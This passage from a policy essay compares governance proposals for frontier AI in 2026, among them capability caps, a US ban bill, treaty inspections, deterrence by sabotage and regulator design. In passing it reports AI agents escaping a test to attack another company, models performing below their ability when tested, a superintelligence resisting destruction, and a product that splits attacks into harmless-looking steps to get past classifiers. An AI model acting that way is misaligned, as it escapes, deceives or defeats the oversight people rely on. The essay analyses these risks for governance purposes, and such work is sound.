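OpenAI has not said who that would be. Constantin notes that the proposal also does not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a developer that broke it. The closest thing to a condition for passing the first limit is that people must still be able to monitor what models do. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the cap "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

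A cap based on general ability would restrict useful skills along with dangerous ones, so defenders and attackers would both lose the next model. It would also do nothing about the skills that GPT-6 Astra already has. Its main benefit for cybersecurity would be to give maintainers more time to fix flaws. At their recent pace, they would need almost four years to patch the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. A pause in new models would help with that backlog only if developers of open-weight models stopped too.

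### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. They announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September.

The sponsors' definition of artificial superintelligence changed between their summary of the bill and its introduction. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' press release introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds people across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

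A model that programs, translates and proves theorems as well as a professional arguably already matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the first definition might have made some models on sale in September illegal. The second probably would not have, but a court would still have to decide what counts as a domain and which people to compare the model with.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor frontier models throughout their lifecycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could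 face the bill's "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution.

For models below the ban's threshold, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Defenders need the same skills for authorised tests, so removing those skills would hurt them too. If officials required only better checks that users had permission, the rule would resemble tiered access.

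Some laboratory employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should take that gamble, the Los Angeles Times reports. Swante Scholz, who writes software for Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. These are the views of a few employees, but those employees know the technology and have little to gain from slowing their employers.

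An American ban would not bind anyone else, which is partly why Amodei calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable". The sponsors accept part of this objection, since their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

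The ban would also be hard to enforce in time. Developers often discover what a model can do only after building it, and a superintelligence might resist being destroyed. The pause on advanced development would therefore probably do more than the ban, because officials could enforce it before anyone built a dangerous system. But defenders and medical researchers would have to wait for better models until the new department was ready, which could take years.

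### Agreement between states

Employees have also pressed for collective restraint. In July 2026, 1,134 people who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that Constantin lists among the calls that preceded OpenAI's proposal. The number of signatures makes the idea harder to dismiss as one chief executive's strategy, but employees can't bind their companies, let alone a foreign government.

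After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risk and a hotline for incidents, ASPI reports. A hotline does not limit what either country builds, but it would help if an American company's agents accidentally broke into Chinese systems, which Beijing might otherwise mistake for a deliberate attack.

Going further would take more trust than the United States and China have in each other. ASPI's digest of a New York Times report says that Chinese researchers and industry figures often see Western warnings of catastrophe as remote or an attempt to protect America's lead. But Chinese officials have warned about loss of control and strengthened their safety guidance. States can also weaken an agreement while writing it. The same digest cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian negotiators removed human review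 of AI-generated targets from a proposed UN agreement on weapons.

The most ambitious plan at the end of 2026 came from Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards he has proposed:

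- People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene when something goes wrong.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for example through science and medicine.

According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham based his warning on a letter in which AISI said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI also said it was highly uncertain.

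With the fourth safeguard, Burnham at least acknowledges that the same systems are useful, but has not said who would get a restricted cyber model or on what terms. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico article, reports that few people know what form the compact will take and that one official describes the approach as something like a "coalition of the willing". A coalition without the United States and China would leave out the countries whose companies build the strongest models, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs both countries.

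American support looks doubtful. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The American centre that tests frontier models gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The British government intends to seek this agreement before introducing AI legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That avoids burdening British companies with rules no other country has, but if the summit fails, Britain could have neither an agreement nor a law in late 2027.

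### What inspectors could check

Any treaty would need a way to catch cheating. In 2023 OpenAI suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers deploy and secure their models. Projects below the threshold would be exempt.

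Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA helps enforce, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and accept inspections. In return, they get help with peaceful uses such as power stations. An AI treaty could similarly offer vetted defensive models to countries that accept inspections. This would give smaller states a reason to join, though they would still depend on whoever ran the models.

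Chips are the easiest thing to check. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later visit the buyer's data centre. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because they use a lot of electricity and satellites can see their cooling equipment.

Limits on training runs are harder to verify, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit proposed one solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a record of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a log of its training. Inspectors could then take some chips at random and check whether their records matched the log. If a developer had tampered with 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But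 the method can't find chips that were never registered.

Progress in training methods would make it easier each year to cheat on a treaty that limits training runs. Suppose the treaty bans runs of 10²⁷ operations or more, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cheat with 100,000 chips would need about 290 days to complete a banned run. If methods became three times as efficient each year, two years later about 11,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time. Those chips would fit in a much smaller building, and the run would be below the treaty's limit.

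Inspectors could hardly detect a new training method, which is only an idea, or a copy of a model's weights, which a spy can carry out on a small drive. Chip records would not show what a finished model can do, and a model that recognises tests might perform below its actual ability on them. A treaty could therefore limit very large new training runs much more reliably than it could control models that already exist.

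Inspectors also cannot make a country stop building nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspections warn other countries, which then have to act.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that, even without a treaty, a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The sabotage would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps go as far as bombing data centres. Since every state would expect this, in their view, none would try to get far ahead.

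They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the world. To make it more stable, they suggest that states build data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate. They also oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, because rivals would notice it and might attack it.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a weakness. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, when there is little doubt that it happened, but it would have to stop a dangerous AI before anyone finished building it, when the evidence is poor. Suppose a state watches ten foreign projects, one of them dangerous, and judges each correctly 90% of the time. On average it would attack 0.9 dangerous projects and 0.9 harmless ones, so about half of its attacks would be mistakes. A sudden advance in pretraining, of the sort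 Pachocki expects, would be especially hard to see from outside.

In principle, this kind of deterrence would leave ordinary defensive models alone, because states would threaten only bids for dominance. But a data centre that trains a frontier model may also run the models that security teams use, so an attack on it would also deprive those teams of their tools. Models that are good at finding flaws would also make sabotage easier, and a state that suffered a cyberattack might not know whether a rival had ordered it or a company's AI agents had carried it out after escaping from a test.

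## Is one governance model enough?

The proposals so far would put a company's managers, a government agency, an international laboratory or a treaty's inspectors in charge. A country could make one body responsible for every serious risk from frontier models, or it could divide the work among several. A single body is probably not enough, because some of the most useful measures are outside any AI regulator's reach, but dividing the work badly could be worse than relying on one body.

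### The case for one body

The same system creates all the risks, often at the same time. The July attack on Hugging Face began as a loss of control inside OpenAI, relied on the hacking skills that misuse rules are meant to contain, and damaged another company. If a country had separate offices for AI accidents, cybercrime and company security, each could reasonably have left the case to the others.

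One body can also weigh risks against benefits. Giving a cyber model to 500 more water companies would help them fix their systems, but each new user adds to the risk of a leak. If separate offices were responsible for preventing leaks and for protecting water systems, the first would tend to refuse and the second to agree. A body responsible for both has a reason to work out how many companies should get the model.

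Separate offices can also give contradictory orders. A safety regulator might require a refusal that the Defense Department treats as a supply chain risk.

Few people argue outright for a single body, but some complaints about the present arrangements could support one. Bollinger and colleagues think fragmented regulation makes it harder to detect and respond to a loss of control. Events in 2026 give this view some support. In April, one of Anthropic's Claude models broke into an outside organisation's systems during a test, and in May OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet. If both companies had recognised and reported these incidents, an office that received both reports could have told every developer to check its tests before July.

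### The case for several

Each risk is easiest to control at a different point. Limits on access can prevent much misuse, but precautions against loss of control have to start during training and internal use. Once anyone can download a comparable model, neither approach helps much, and the remaining option is to protect hospitals, networks and laboratories better.

Loss of control is also harder to study than misuse. To judge the risk of misuse, testers can ask a model to write an exploit and see whether it works, and police can count frauds and break-ins. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication (a model copying itself to other computers). It rates each study on whether it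 measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory.

They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so the judgment doesn't account for the incidents of summer 2026. Strong evidence may never exist for the most dangerous properties, because a responsible researcher can't, for example, let a model try to spread across the real internet.

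A regulator that demanded the same proof for every risk would therefore act on fraud and neglect loss of control. Uuk and colleagues recommend adjusting the standard to the type of risk. That seems right, but a lower standard of proof makes it easier for officials to block a model for bad reasons. The law should therefore state the standard in advance.

Risks also differ in how quickly someone has to respond. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would prioritize fast reporting for harms that spread quickly but stay fairly small in each case, and long-term monitoring for effects that build up slowly. If harm could be both fast and irreversible, they want deployment to wait for dangerous-capability tests and plans for humans to take over.

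The table shows where each risk seems easiest to control, and by whom.

| Risk | Best stage to act | Who should decide | Main tools | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for cyberattacks | Release | The developer, with a regulator able to overrule it | Tiered access, classifiers, account monitoring | Hours |
| Misuse for biological weapons | Before release, and when someone orders materials | A regulator and the health authorities | Blocking dangerous help, screening DNA orders | Days to months |
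| Loss of control in training | Before and during the run | The developer's safety staff and an outside supervisor | Isolation, monitoring, a tested way to stop | Seconds to minutes |
| Loss of control in internal use | Before staff get the model | The developer's safety staff and an outside supervisor | Safety case, narrow permissions, waiting period | Days to weeks |
| Errors in ordinary use | When an organisation adopts the model | The organisation using it | Human review, limits on what an agent may change | Depends on the task |
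| Spread of capability | Before open-weight models catch up | Governments, utilities, hospitals and software maintainers | Patching, replacing old systems, backups | Months to years |

For errors in ordinary use, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public bodies classify each use by type of risk, by sector and by whether they can reverse a mistake. It also recommends that they set triggers for action in advance. For example, a tax office could automatically suspend an agent once it had sent a certain number of wrong bills.

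Having several bodies does not require a new agency for every row of the table. One regulator could cover training, internal use and release, because it would deal with the developer in all three. But it could hardly manage every hospital's computers as well.

### What nuclear power and aviation suggest

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for running the nuclear weapons programme, promoting civil nuclear power and protecting the public from radiation. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said its safety rules were too weak, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the safety work. By 1974 supporters of nuclear power agreed with critics that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters had good reason to agree, since people are unlikely to trust a safety judgement from an agency whose job is to promote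 reactors. Congress split the commission into two agencies, which opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

The FAA, which regulates US aviation, also used to have a duty to promote the industry. After ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida in May 1996, critics said the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety, a former FAA inspector recalls (Lunken, in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*). That October, Congress removed the wording about promotion from the law.

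Neither change was enough to make a regulator effective. The NRC had been independent for four years when about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island. In aviation, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points to the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. A regulator also needs enough skilled staff to do its own checking.

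Both cases support separating promotion from safety, but not creating a separate regulator for every danger. The NRC and the FAA each remained responsible for many kinds of hazard. Aviation also separates crash investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the FAA, partly because the FAA may be at fault. American AI has no equivalent, and the outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack could do so because OpenAI gave them access.

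The nuclear comparison fails in two ways. First, a reactor takes years to build and stays in one place, so inspectors can examine it before anyone switches it on. A model can cause harm during training, and a thief can copy it. Second, wider access to a cyber model is partly a safety measure, so a regulator that considered only accidents might delay a tool that hospitals need. An AI regulator should therefore have to weigh the harm caused by delay, but should have no duty to help AI companies grow.

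Aviation regulators learn from millions of flights by similar aircraft, and they can ground an aircraft type that proves dangerous. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. A model might also behave more safely when it detects that it is being tested, which an aircraft can't do.

### Who sees the pattern, and who can stop it?

Bank regulation is one way to combine common rules with separate decision-makers. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators added rules for risks that build up across many banks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar approach for models that developers use internally.

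In the first layer of his design, developers and outside testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a working group with response plans ready for that kind of threat. It would also watch for patterns, such as the same jailbreak working on models from two laboratories.

In the second layer, riskier models need more testing, more independent audits and tighter limits. One of the scores that sets these requirements is:

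effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A widely used model with 100 units of training compute, an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.8 would score 72. If the developer isolated it and its reach fell to 0.01, it would score 0.9.

That is a serious weakness, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A developer would get a low score by assuming that its isolation works, as OpenAI wrongly did. Mehta partly deals with this by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models. A minimum of 0.1 would raise the isolated model's score to 9, still only an eighth of the score for wide use.

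Nobody has yet piloted the system, and Mehta concedes that its numbers could give false assurance. He also warns that officials could use the reports to spy on companies or punish them, and proposes legal limits on that use. He suggests the Bureau of Industry and Security and CAISI as American hosts. Both are in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, so the arrangement might repeat the problem of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

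The most useful part of the banking comparison may be the division of labour. An international committee in Basel sets standards and, with no global bank regulator, each country's supervisors apply them. AI regulators could likewise share definitions and reporting forms while leaving decisions to different people.

A shared report is of little use if nobody who reads it can act. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish a map of who can stop a training run, a release or an agent, and who can override them. They ask for a named person, a date, a measurable number, and a stop that someone has used or tested under observation. If nobody has tested the stop, the laboratory should say so.

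OpenAI's Control Room shows why the map would help. It can halt a research job within 35 seconds, but an outsider can't tell from that who may give the order or who could overrule it. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that, as far as they can see, no laboratory has described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. Publishing a map would require few resources and wouldn't reveal how a model works. It also wouldn't give anybody new powers, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose contracts and then laws as later steps. Three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may benefit if it is adopted.

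Giving more bodies the power to stop a model makes it more likely that a harmless one will be stopped. Suppose three bodies each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly object to a harmless one 10% of the time, independently. Their combined error rates depend on how many of them must object to stop a model.

| Rule | Dangerous models that get through | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|
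| One body decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any of the three can block | 0.8% | 27% |
| All three must agree to block | 49% | 0.1% |

Giving each of the three bodies a veto makes sense for a training run that might cause irreversible harm. It makes less sense for a patching tool that hospitals are waiting for, where one accountable body and a quick appeal would probably work better. The three bodies would also do worse than the table suggests if they all relied on the same tests.

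### Risks that appear after release

Most developer policies and AI laws focus on the model itself, but people can make a finished model more capable without retraining it. Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains". Most of them, including Altman, work at Google DeepMind.

A user can make a model more capable in three ways. The first is to let it use more computing power on each problem. In one study, a small open-weight model from the Qwen family matched larger reasoning models this way. The second is to build tools around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. The third is to give the model something the developer lacks. An intelligence agency, for example, could give it a secret list of software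 flaws.

A test before release can miss all of these, so Goemans and colleagues want to add oversight of the companies that build powerful products on top of models, of developers as organisations, of agents and their permissions, and of cloud providers. They acknowledge the objection that this could become an inefficient patchwork, and that the base model still limits what anyone can build on it.

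The paper's diagnosis is convincing, but some of its remedies are weak. Cloud providers could look for unusual computing loads, but a hospital group scanning its own code might look much like a criminal scanning someone else's. Closer monitoring would also raise privacy problems, as the paper acknowledges. Google would benefit if its customers took on more of the responsibility, though in some cases the customers do know more about what their own products can do.

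Societal resilience means making people and institutions better able to withstand and recover from harm, whoever built the model. A hospital with tested backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used Mythos 5 or a free Chinese model. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen orders carefully.

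The Stimson Center wants governments to put this kind of work ahead of restrictions on access. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. The Center's priorities make sense for cyber risk, where restrictions gain only a few months. They make less sense for a newly designed virus, which could spread much faster than health services could prepare, or for a severe loss of control that nobody could reverse.

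There is also no institution that is obviously responsible for resilience. AI companies earn money from the models, but hospitals, schools and water companies pay to prepare for the attacks. An AI regulator could identify the danger, but it would need a finance ministry to pay for the repairs.

### One model from training to open weights

Suppose a developer is training a model that is much better than any other at both patching software and breaking into it. The developer's country has a safety regulator with evaluators inside the company. It also has a clearinghouse for incident reports, a vetting scheme for cyber defenders and a fund for replacing old computer systems.

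During training, the developer's own staff have to act first. If the model starts looking for a way out of its isolated network, they stop training and tell the evaluators and the clearinghouse. The regulator decides whether training may resume. The clearinghouse must warn other developers about the weakness quickly without giving attackers a guide to it. In late 2026, no American law written for AI gave a regulator the power to keep training stopped, so that power would be new.

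When training ends, the company's security team wants to use the model immediately to find flaws in the company's systems, while the alignment team wants more time to test it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would probably exempt security work, so the model could get access to sensitive code when staff knew least about how it behaved. The company could reduce this risk by giving the model a copy of the code on an isolated network and having people review and install its patches.

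In the next stage, restricted release, the developer and the regulator choose which cyber defenders get access first, perhaps while government testing continues. According to the Stimson Center, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of some models for up to 30 days before release. This screening shortens the defenders' head start. Intelligence agencies might also want to keep some of the flaws they find during screening secret, so the people who decide which flaws to disclose should not work for those agencies. The largest gap is in installing fixes, because the volunteer software maintainers who do this work need time and money, and none of these bodies employs them.

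Before wide release, the developer adds classifiers that block most attacks. A start-up then builds a product that breaks an attack into harmless-looking steps and runs thousands of attempts at each. The start-up knows how its product works, the developer sees the requests, and the cloud provider sees the computing load. Each sees only part of the activity, so any of them might miss the danger. The regulator could require large customers to report big jumps in ability, and require the developer to retest the model after each report.

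Finally, a foreign rival publishes the weights of a model that is just as good at cyberattacks. Vetting users now protects very little, and the developer has good reason to relax its cyber restrictions so that more defenders can keep up. But it has no reason to relax its isolation of models in training or its limits on agents, because the rival's release doesn't make the developer's models less likely to escape. Its biological safeguards should change only if the rival's model gives the same dangerous help, and perhaps not even then. A single rule that let developers relax their safeguards whenever a competitor caught up would treat all three risks alike. The need to treat them differently is the best practical argument for separate rules, even if one regulator enforces most of them.

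By then, the hospitals and water companies have to rely mainly on their own protection. Replacing their old systems takes years, so the fund would have to start paying long before the developer begins training the model.
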